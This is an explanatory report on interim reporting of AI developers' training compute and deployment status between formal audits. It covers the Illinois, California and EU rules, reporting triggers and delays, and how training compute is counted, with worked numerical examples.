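# Interim reporting of AI training compute and deployment status between formal audits

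## What interim reports add to a full audit

Interim reporting means filing small, frequent reports on an AI developer between full audits. A full audit is an independent examination of the developer against stated criteria, and it ends in a signed conclusion. Interim reports are much less detailed and cover how much computing power the developer has used for training, which training runs it has planned or under way, and which of its models are in use, by whom and under what limits.

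Interim reports are meant to capture changes that happen between audits. An audit describes a company at one date, but training runs start and finish within months, and a model can go from testing to general release in weeks. The first American state law to require full audits of the largest AI developers does not impose that requirement until 2028, so interim reporting is for now mostly a plan to fill the gaps between audits that no one has yet carried out.

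### What a full audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for such an audit. Outside experts would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, which means its models and software, its computing hardware, and its decision-making. Brundage and colleagues argue that examining only released products would miss too much, because a model can do harm even if the company never puts it in a product.

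The evidence proposed for a full audit includes model internals, training records, staff interviews, governance minutes and memos, and compute allocation. Because this includes compute allocation, an auditor can already answer most of the questions an interim report covers, and answer them better, but only for the period audited.

Current practice falls well short of this design. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that developers mostly commission outside tests of particular model capabilities and obtain standard security certificates. They saw little evidence of independent checks on company-wide governance, and judged that external reviewers now mostly do not examine the risks of using a powerful model in-house before release.

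An audit team might spend a month working out whether a company's monitoring would catch the theft of a model, while an interim report gives the number of operations that the company's cluster has performed since the last report. The company compiles the interim report from its own logs, and usually nobody outside has checked it. Readers can normally hope for limited assurance at most, meaning a reviewer's statement that nothing wrong came to notice. (Full audits also vary in strength, and Brundage and colleagues grade them on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.) An interim report therefore cannot renew an audit's conclusion, but it can show whether the facts behind that conclusion still hold, which an annual audit cannot do by itself.

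### The basic terms, with one invented developer

Suppose an auditor signs a clean conclusion on a developer on 31 January. On 1 March, the developer starts using 20,000 chips for a new model.

A **FLOP** is one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point, such as 2.5 × 1.3. People also use the abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. Legal thresholds are set in total operations, but even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a careful comparison of state and international AI rules from a Washington think tank, expands the abbreviation as operations per second when describing them.

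**Training compute** is the total number of operations used to produce a model, counted under a stated rule about what to include. If each chip in a cluster of 20,000 chips actually performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the cluster performs 10¹⁹ a second, or about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days.

The rule on what to include soon affects the model's legal status. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. In mid-June the invented developer's model is below the threshold. Another 23 days of reinforcement learning on the same cluster add about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, bringing the total to roughly 1.06 × 10²⁶. The model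 becomes a frontier model in Illinois without any announcement.

A **training run** is one continuous or resumed use of a computing cluster to train a model. If a power fault stops a March training job for two days and engineers restart it from a saved copy, it is still one run. Reinforcement learning on the same model that summer is a second run, so a list of runs and a total per model are separate pieces of information.

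**Internal deployment** is the use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems, whether or not the company ever releases it. Here, the developer's engineers start using the new model to write the company's software in June. Illinois law uses "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties and calls in-house use "internal use". A company can therefore truthfully tell the state that it has not deployed a model, even if half its staff depend on it.

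**Deployment status** is whether a model is in testing, internal use, limited release or general release, or has been paused or withdrawn. The invented model is in internal use in June, goes to forty selected customers in August, and is paused in September after something goes wrong. The January audit covers none of this, and the next audit is four months away.

### Which audits are coming, and when

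Illinois has gone furthest, with an AI safety act that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, "large frontier developers" must retain an independent third-party auditor every year. These are companies that train frontier models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and up to $3 million for later ones.

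Under the act, neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor must sign a report that states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviation, assesses internal controls in detail, and sets out the method and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

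This is a compliance audit, which is narrower than the audit Brundage and colleagues propose. The auditor checks whether the company did what one section of the act requires: keep and follow a published safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state periodic summaries of risk from internal use, and avoid materially misleading statements. That section does not require the company to count compute or list training runs, although whether the act covers a model depends on compute. The act sets the date when a developer must begin retaining an auditor but no deadline for the auditor's report, so the first conclusion could be published well after January 2028.

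A California bill that became law in September 2026 regulates AI auditors but does not require any company to undergo an audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. A registered auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. These reports would give designers of interim reports a list of what to ask for. The law's companion, SB 813, sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and CIO Dive describes the two as a single framework.

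The third promise is federal and voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that its main parts are internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces wording that commits each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. The commitment as quoted there has no start date or frequency. *US AI accord* (Business Standard) points out that the Accord also doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe one method of testing. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune comment piece whose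 headline refers to a "giant loophole" in the deal, asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so she has a stake in the answer, but the question is reasonable given how few details the commitment includes.

There is little beyond these three. A CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026 found that the frontier AI laws of California and New York leave third-party audits optional and only require developers to disclose whether they used one. The EU's AI Act does not mandate third-party evaluations either.

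### How fast a conclusion ages

Some audit findings stay true for a long time. Gomez and colleagues rate how quickly assurance degrades at different levels of a company. They call the rate low for governance, since boards and lines of authority seldom change, and medium for the systems around a model, such as logging and access control. They call it high for the models themselves, because people find new ways around safeguards, designs change, and earlier test results stop describing the model in use. These ratings are based on reasoning rather than measurement, but their order is hard to dispute. It suggests that a yearly audit may be adequate for establishing who can stop a release but poor for establishing what is running today.

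Gomez and colleagues cite Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and the compute they use, as finding that a major model is released roughly every 110 days and that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that release rate, about three major models come out between one annual audit and the next. Under the Illinois timetable, a developer may take 30 days to publish its audit summary, so more than a quarter of the usual gap between releases can pass before the public can read it.

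The release rate describes frontier developers in general, and some companies will release less often. The growth in training compute is more relevant to compute reports. Training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, so it doubles every five or six months. If a company kept up with that trend, an auditor who judged its safeguards against its largest run in January could expect a run twice as large by midsummer.

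Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They propose that every audit finding state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and that it lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. For instance, an auditor might write that a finding holds as long as the model stays in limited release and receives no further training above a stated amount. I don't see how this can work unless someone outside the company learns when the condition has failed.

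 An interim report is the obvious channel.

### Who reads an interim report, and what they can do with it

A regulator can act on an interim report. Most simply, it can compare the reported compute total with a legal threshold and write to the company when the total gets close. The report also puts the company on record. In Illinois, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a dated report gives that office a specific statement to compare with what later comes out.

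Interim reports help the auditor mainly with planning and comparison. If a report shows that a model has moved from internal use to general release, the auditor can judge whether the last audit's conclusion still holds and say so, or start the next audit with that change. At the next audit, the auditor also has a year of dated claims to test against the underlying logs, and a company can revise its recollection of events much more easily than a figure it has already filed. These benefits depend on the auditor receiving the reports, however. The audit section of the Illinois act gives the auditor access to materials for the audit itself but does not require the developer to tell the auditor about changes between audits.

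The public can do the least with interim reports. Customers, journalists and outside researchers can compare a published report with a company's announcements and ask about a model that is no longer listed, but they cannot inspect the logs, and often they will not see the report. Illinois exempts the summaries of internal-use risk from its freedom of information law. This is reasonable, since a detailed account of an unreleased model could help a competitor or a thief, but it means the public has to rely largely on the regulator and the auditor to read such reports properly.

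Legislators wrote most of the existing rules for purposes other than reporting between audits. The duties common to all nine frameworks that CSIS compared were to adopt and publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks. Most of those frameworks require no audit, so their drafters had no reason to provide for reports between audits. Incident reports alert the authorities to an emergency, and the reports that accompany a new model inform people about a release. Even the Illinois summaries of internal-use risk, which by default are due every three months, go to an emergency management agency and cover catastrophic risk, not compute. Anyone who wants to track a developer between audits has to piece together information from duties like these, and borrow from finance, banking, nuclear safeguards and emissions control where AI law has no relevant rules.

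## Setting the interval and the events that trigger a report

A rule can require an interim report on a fixed date, after a particular event, when a measured quantity passes a threshold, or when someone with authority asks for it. Each method leaves gaps, so most existing rules combine two or more. Timing matters because a large training run can start and finish within a single quarter.

### Four ways to make a report due

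The simplest trigger is a fixed schedule. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. With fixed dates, the regulator knows when a report is missing, whereas silence under an event trigger could mean either that nothing happened or that the company didn't report it.

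The drawback of a fixed schedule is that events between two reporting dates go unreported until the later one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be a substantially different system. When the quarterly report is due, the two state laws require only a summary, not the underlying test data.

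An event trigger sets a reporting deadline that runs from a specific event, such as a release or a security breach. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, uses this approach for serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, a company must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

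Event-triggered reporting works well when the event is unmistakable, such as a public release on a known date. Internal use often has no clear start date. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can move from experiment to everyday reliance without any moment that clearly counts as deployment.

A threshold is an event defined by a number, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the Illinois act. Anyone with the logs can check whether a model has crossed it, but the number is only a proxy for risk. Brundage and colleagues give pre-training compute, the computing power used in the first long stage of building a language model, as an example of a proxy that became less reliable. Early rules used it to decide which models to cover, but reinforcement learning and the computing power used to run finished models have since become more important. The Illinois definition counts reinforcement learning, but a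 developer can still make a model more capable without raising the total by letting it compute for longer on each answer.

Any threshold will require heavy paperwork for some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Each model can also cross a single threshold only once, so a model that passed 10²⁶ last year will trigger no new report at 5 × 10²⁶ unless the rule sets further steps, for example at each doubling.

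The last method is for a regulator to request information when it needs it. The European Commission's powers to ask providers for information and for access to models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A federal bill introduced in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the US Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Requests can cover much more detail than routine reports, and they add no work unless someone makes one.

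However, the official has to know whom to ask and what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with models that never leave the company: the regulator cannot demand information from a developer until it has shown that the law covers that developer, but it needs the same information to show this. New York partly solves the problem by requiring large developers to register and to renew every two years, which gives officials a list of companies but not of their models. Routine reports could supply the other information officials need to make a useful request.

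### Matching the timing to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check each part of a company about as often as it changes. Governance, safety culture, incident response and general security would get a deep assessment once or twice a year. Discrete events, namely training runs, releases, further training and incidents, could each trigger a review of whether the company applied its controls and made sound decisions about risk. They want automated monitoring for what changes fastest, such as a model's behaviour, its configuration and how people use it. This monitoring would log changes and raise an alert when a system departs from what the auditor certified. They add that the frequency of checks should also depend on how much a change affects risk, since some changes affect it far more than others.

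This scheme was designed for auditors, so it needs some adjustment for reports that a company files about itself. Most entries in an interim report are events, such as the start of a training run or a model's release to its first customers. Software can log the running total of compute, which changes every second, without anyone writing a report. Matters that change slowly generally don't belong in an interim report unless something unusual happens, such as the company abolishing its safety committee.

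Brundage and colleagues suggest "live certification" so that audit findings lapse when a key assumption fails. Each certificate would state what counts as a material change, and the company would keep its records of the underlying conditions up to date and warn the auditor of coming changes. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. A cruder alternative is an expiry date, which ends the certificate whether or not anything has changed.

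Other industries already require organisations to respond to changes. An organisation with an information-security certificate has to maintain its controls continuously and correct weaknesses as conditions change. In aviation, an organisation has to apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. But AI developers may update their systems far more often than companies in other regulated industries change their products, and the effects of those updates can be subtle or build up slowly.

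Suspending a certificate after every edit to a model's standing instructions would leave it suspended most of the time, and customers would learn to ignore it. But if only a new generation of models triggered a suspension, the certificate would continue to cover systems that the auditor had never seen. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes, but they don't say which changes should trigger a suspension.

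### What counts as a material change

Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but in AI there is no consensus on, for instance, how large a gain in capability should require a new certificate.

EU drafters faced the same difficulty. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to reassess its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, has been or will be "materially undermined". The company must then give the EU's AI Office any updated framework within five business days of confirming it. The code's examples include serious incidents, near misses, safeguards that have become "materially less effective" and models with "materially changed capabilities". Two of these examples repeat the word they are meant to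 explain.

The code also requires companies to test their models at "trigger points", which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the computing power used to run the model. This is a good list of measurable triggers, but each company chooses and justifies its own, and reaching one leads to a light round of internal testing rather than a report to the regulator.

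California and New York leave the definition to the developer too. Its published framework must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could call each small change immaterial and never reach its own trigger. Suppose the company's policy is to ignore any update that adds less than 5% to a model's training compute. Twenty updates of 4% each would more than double the total (1.04²⁰ ≈ 2.2) without triggering a report. The obvious remedy is to measure change from the last audited version instead of the previous one, so that small updates add up. This is simple arithmetic for compute, but measuring change in capability takes more work, though it is feasible, because someone must keep the audited version and rerun the same tests.

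Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, offer a fuller procedure, in the form of three questions that a developer would ask about each internal system:

1. Does it pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. Adding one tool or fixing a bug does not count by itself.
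2. Does the change invalidate the previous safety case, meaning the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe? If so, an update is due within 14 days. It covers everything if the old argument has largely failed, and only the changed parts if it has partly failed.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, a report is due anyway, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

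Anthropic used an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, six weeks later. On a quarterly schedule, that whole period could fall between two reports. Under a 14-day deadline counted from the first day of internal use, a regulator would have had a report by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

The second question still depends on the developer's own judgement, so a company that wants to avoid reporting can decide that its old argument is still valid. But it would have to put that claim in writing in its next quarterly report.

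### How late the news can arrive

Suppose a company starts a training run the day after a reporting period begins. The run stays unreported until the period ends. The company then needs time to compile and file the report, and the regulator needs time to read it. So:

*worst-case delay = reporting interval + filing lag + review time*

With a 91-day quarter, 15 days to file and 30 days to review, the longest delay between an event and the end of the regulator's review is 136 days. If events fall evenly across the quarter, the average delay is about 90 days, because the average event waits half the interval. With the same filing and review times, monthly reports reduce the longest delay to 75 days and weekly reports reduce it to 52. Moving from quarterly to weekly reports therefore cuts the interval by more than 90% but the longest delay by only about 60%, because filing and review still take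 45 days. A regulator that wants information sooner has to shorten those steps as well.

When an event triggers a report, the delay depends on how long the company takes to recognise the event instead of on the interval. Recognition can take an hour for a public release and many months for a gradual change in internal use. When a report is made on request, the delay has no upper limit, because the request may never come.

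What a developer can do in 136 days depends on its hardware. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips never reach their peak on real work, and the share they do achieve is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. The table compares this cluster with one ten times larger.

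| | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| Total in a 91-day quarter | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Total in a 136-day delay | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |

On the smaller cluster, a run that begins on 1 January passes 10²⁶ FLOP before the end of the month. The quarter closes on 31 March, the company files its report on 15 April, and the regulator finishes reading it in mid-May. By then the company may have been using the model internally for three and a half months. A developer would probably divide the cluster among several jobs, but even with half the chips, the run would take 58 days and finish within the quarter.

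Nuclear inspectors base the timing of inspections on how quickly a state could turn material into a weapon, and the same reasoning works for compute. If a regulator wants to hear of any 10²⁶ run before it is complete, the reporting interval, filing lag and review time must total less than 29 days on the smaller cluster. Reports every two weeks, with five days to file and a week to review, would meet this limit. On the larger cluster the limit is 2.9 days, which is probably too short for any report written and reviewed by people.

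Threshold reports have the same problem. The larger cluster adds 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks, so with a two-week filing deadline, a model that had just crossed 10²⁶ FLOP could be at nearly six times that level when the report arrived. Very large clusters therefore need either a forecast filed before the run or automatic reporting of the figures.

### The cost of reporting more often

More frequent reports take more staff time on both sides. Gomez and colleagues considered this question for internal audits, which a company's own audit function carries out for its board. They found that quarterly or half-yearly audits of the same area are rarely documented, even in high-risk industries, because each one can take several weeks of interviews, document requests and follow-up. They warn that frequent audits can cause "assurance fatigue" and divert people who work on safety. Even a quick unscheduled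 review takes six to eight weeks. Continuous automated auditing puts less strain on staff, but it is expensive to set up, it exposes large amounts of sensitive data, and somebody has to check the auditing software.

An interim report is much smaller than an audit, and the time needed to review it depends mainly on its contents. Suppose a regulator oversees six developers and an official needs half a day to check a one-page table of compute figures. Weekly tables from all six would take 156 working days a year, which is less than one full-time job. If a full written risk report takes 20 days to review properly, quarterly reports would take 480 days, or a little over two jobs, and weekly ones would need about 28 people. Brundage and colleagues put the staff of METR, one of the best-known independent evaluators of AI models, at 21 to 50, and estimate that only a few hundred people in specialised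 bodies evaluate the safety of frontier AI full time. No regulator will assign 28 of them to review weekly risk reports. Weekly compute tables are feasible, however, and on these assumptions they take less time to review than quarterly risk reports.

Frequent reports also make important changes harder to find among trivial ones. Internal models are often short-lived variants, and requiring a report on each would produce a long list of models that no longer exist. Delaney and colleagues suggest that where several similar models are in use, a developer should report on the riskiest and explain why the argument extends to the rest. They would also let a routine quarterly report largely reaffirm the last one if little has changed, while updating figures such as the number of people with access. This seems sensible as long as the company still has to file when nothing has changed. Otherwise the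 regulator loses the main benefit of a fixed schedule, which is being able to notice a missing report.

People in company finance have long disagreed about whether quarterly reporting makes managers short-sighted. That worry applies less to a compute log, which contains no profit figure to inflate, though a developer could still time its runs around a known cut-off date.

### Which facts suit which trigger

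Compute totals suit a short, fixed reporting interval because they change constantly and take little effort to report once a company has automated the count. Monthly reports are a reasonable starting point for a cluster of 100,000 chips, and weekly reports for a cluster of a million. Thresholds at each doubling of a model's training compute above 10²⁶ operations would trigger additional reports.

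For a large planned run, the best trigger is a forecast threshold. The company reports when it approves a run that it expects to exceed a set amount of compute. EU law requires notice within two weeks, while a US proposal would have relied on quarterly filings. The run's start, end and any long pause also have clear dates, and a few days is enough time to report them.

Changes in deployment status should also trigger a report, but the move into internal use needs a measurable definition, because otherwise the developer can always say that it is still experimenting. A rule could use the first day that more than 50 employees have access to the model, or the first day that the model can change the company's working code without a person approving each change. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it would be easier to enforce than the California and New York wording, which refers to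 using a model "extensively" in-house without defining the word.

Developers can report small modifications to a model already in use quarterly, measuring the total change since the last audit, but should report within 14 days if the safety case fails between quarterly reports. Reporting on governance can normally wait for the annual audit. Raw logs, test results and the reasoning behind a decision are too bulky and too sensitive to send routinely, so a regulator should use the regular reports to decide which of these to request.

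## Counting training compute while a run is under way

A monthly compute table is useful only if the total measures the same thing every month and at every company. Developers can calculate it from the hardware they used or from the model's design. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods in an annex. The count matters in the EU because the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main training run begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, keep monitoring actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life.

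### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

*C = N × L × H × U*

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster of 100,000 chips adds about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the cluster mixes types of chip, H is their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

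The number of chips and the running time come from the cluster's records. Utilisation is harder to establish, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for another calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a range of 20% to 60% for language models. A developer that guessed 40% could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

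A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it is processing. A typical chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The developer has to take H and U from the same format, or the total can be off by a factor of two. Under the annex, operations at every precision count equally, so a team that switches to 8-bit training can nearly double the rate at which its total grows without adding chips.

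### Counting from the model

The other method needs no information about chips. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter, or weight, takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again. Training on one token therefore takes about six operations per parameter:

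*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One of the annex's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, and comes to 1.3 × 10²³. The much smaller model took more compute to train.

The annex offers this formula for some large, dense models built on the transformer, the standard design for language models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models are instead a mixture of experts, which contains many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them. The annex has no formula for these, but its general instruction to count the operations in each pass implies what Erben and colleagues state directly, that P should be the number of parameters active for each token. For a model with 2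 trillion parameters, of which 400 billion are active, using the full number would overstate training compute by a factor of five.

The formula leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. The omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%.

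Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because the model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Applying the formula to the learning step alone would miss more than 99% of the compute. The hardware method includes the search because it covers everything the chips did.

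The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading AI developers, accepts both methods in its 2024 *Issue Brief* but considers the formula more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and does not require a company to reveal its model's design. The formula seems better for pre-training, where a token counter gives a nearly exact total, and the hardware method for reinforcement learning. A developer that uses both throughout a run can also catch its own mistakes.

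### A ledger for one model

Suppose the example cluster trains a mixture of experts with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 3.33 × 10¹³ tokens. Pre-training takes

6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 3.33 × 10¹³ ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which the cluster can perform in 23 days at 40% utilisation. Reinforcement learning then adds 3 × 10²⁵ in a little under nine days, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The model passes the 10²⁶ line in Illinois law on day 29, six days into reinforcement learning. Under a rule that counted pre-training alone, it would have stayed 20% below the line.

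Even a rule that covers reinforcement learning can give different totals, depending on which parts of the reinforcement-learning compute it counts. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from one takes six. If the developer trains on a quarter of the tokens that the model produces, four-sevenths of the reinforcement-learning compute goes into producing attempts, and the other three-sevenths, 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, goes into changing the parameters. Counting only the latter brings the total to 9.3 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. The annex uses such a narrow count for ordinary general-purpose models, but a broader, cumulative one to decide whether a model poses systemic risk.

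Now suppose the developer keeps its ledger from chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 40%, when the chips are really achieving 35%.

| Time since the start | Ledger at an assumed 40% | True total at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Day 14 | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Day 23, switch to reinforcement learning | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Day 29 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |
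| Day 32, end of training | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |

A difference of five percentage points in utilisation puts the model on the other side of the threshold. The token counter would have shown the mistake by day 23, because at 35% utilisation the cluster would have processed only 2.9 × 10¹³ tokens instead of the planned 3.33 × 10¹³. If the developer then completed the original plan, training would take about 36 days and the total would still be 1.1 × 10²⁶. Low utilisation therefore delays the crossing but doesn't prevent it when the training plan is fixed. It reduces the final total only when the developer stops on a fixed date.

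### How much error to allow

The European Commission accepts any method as long as the developer believes its estimate to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. With that margin, any report between 7.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶ leaves it unclear whether the model has passed 10²⁶. The example cluster would take 19 days to cross that range. Around the EU's own threshold of 10²⁵, the equivalent range is a tenth as wide and the cluster would cross it in two days, so the margin makes little practical difference there for large developers.

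Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one by each method, for models whose developers had published enough information. On average, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, which is more than the 30% margin allows. But outsiders made these estimates, and a developer with its own logs should do much better.

Recomputation is one avoidable source of error. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. The annex and the Forum's brief both exclude these repeated calculations from the total because they add nothing to what the model can do, but a chip's activity log includes them. In the worst case, the chips repeat the whole forward pass and perform eight operations per parameter instead of six. A total taken directly from the log would then be a third too high. The excess would be 25% of the reported figure,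 which is most of the Commission's 30% margin. A smaller amount of recomputation could also explain the gap in the table above, if the chips ran at 40% of their peak but an eighth of that work was repetition.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 9.6 × 10²⁵, this gives 1.03 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. Averaging is reasonable when nobody can explain why the estimates disagree. In the example, however, the token counter explains the disagreement, and averaging would give a less accurate result than using the correct estimate alone. A regulator would do better to ask why the estimates differ before averaging them.

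### What belongs in the total

The annex's general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It leaves out tests of the finished model, such as safety evaluations, and research that helped only because people learned from it. Most disputes concern compute that affected the model indirectly.

**Synthetic data** is text that one model writes for training another. The annex counts the compute used to generate it, including any samples the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. Because of this exception, a developer can reduce its official total by publishing the dataset. Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that other models could reuse, because it resembles any other dataset and an auditor often cannot tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the preamble of the AI Act, which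 lists synthetic data generation as part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, which used an unusually large amount of it, took about 25% as much compute as the model's pre-training. The same share in the ledger above would add 2 × 10²⁵ and bring the model to the Illinois threshold before reinforcement learning had started.

In **distillation**, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the ledger's model teaches a student with 10¹¹ active parameters, using the same 3.33 × 10¹³ tokens. Training the student takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and running the teacher over those tokens takes another 2.7 × 10²⁵. The annex excludes the compute used to train the teacher but not the compute used to run it, so its general rule probably covers the latter and the student's total is 4.7 × 10²⁵. Adding the teacher's training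 would raise the total to 1.6 × 10²⁶. Neither total is satisfactory, because the lower one leaves out the source of the student's abilities and the higher one would count the same 1.1 × 10²⁶ again for every student the teacher ever has.

The annex treats reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, in a similar way. It excludes the compute used to train them but does not address the compute used to run them. *Thomson*, a 2026 paper on a family of language models, is a rare published example of a developer applying the annex's hardware formula. The developer set aside 32 extra chips in each reinforcement-learning stage to run a model that graded the answers, and counted those chips as a separate block.

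**Failed runs** are less controversial in principle. Erben and colleagues and the Forum leave out discarded branches, which are versions the developer tried and abandoned, and the annex excludes exploratory research. But these rules assume that training is over, and during a run nobody knows which branches the developer will keep. An interim ledger therefore has to count every live branch as part of a possible model and remove the abandoned ones later, noting the date and the amount. If engineers find a fault and go back to a copy saved two days earlier, the chips have performed 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP that contributed nothing to the model. The hardware total will include this work, but a token count that restarts from the saved copy will not.

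**Reused checkpoints** are saved copies of a model that become the starting point for another. Under the annex, their training compute carries over, so a new model built on the one in the ledger starts at 1.1 × 10²⁶. For merged models, Erben and colleagues would count any shared ancestor once and then add the separate training of each branch. As an exception, they would count only the largest model in a mixture of experts assembled from existing models. Ten models of 10²⁵ each would count as 10²⁶ under the annex but 10²⁵ under this exception. They admit that a developer could use the exception to hide compute, though they had seen no sign of this.

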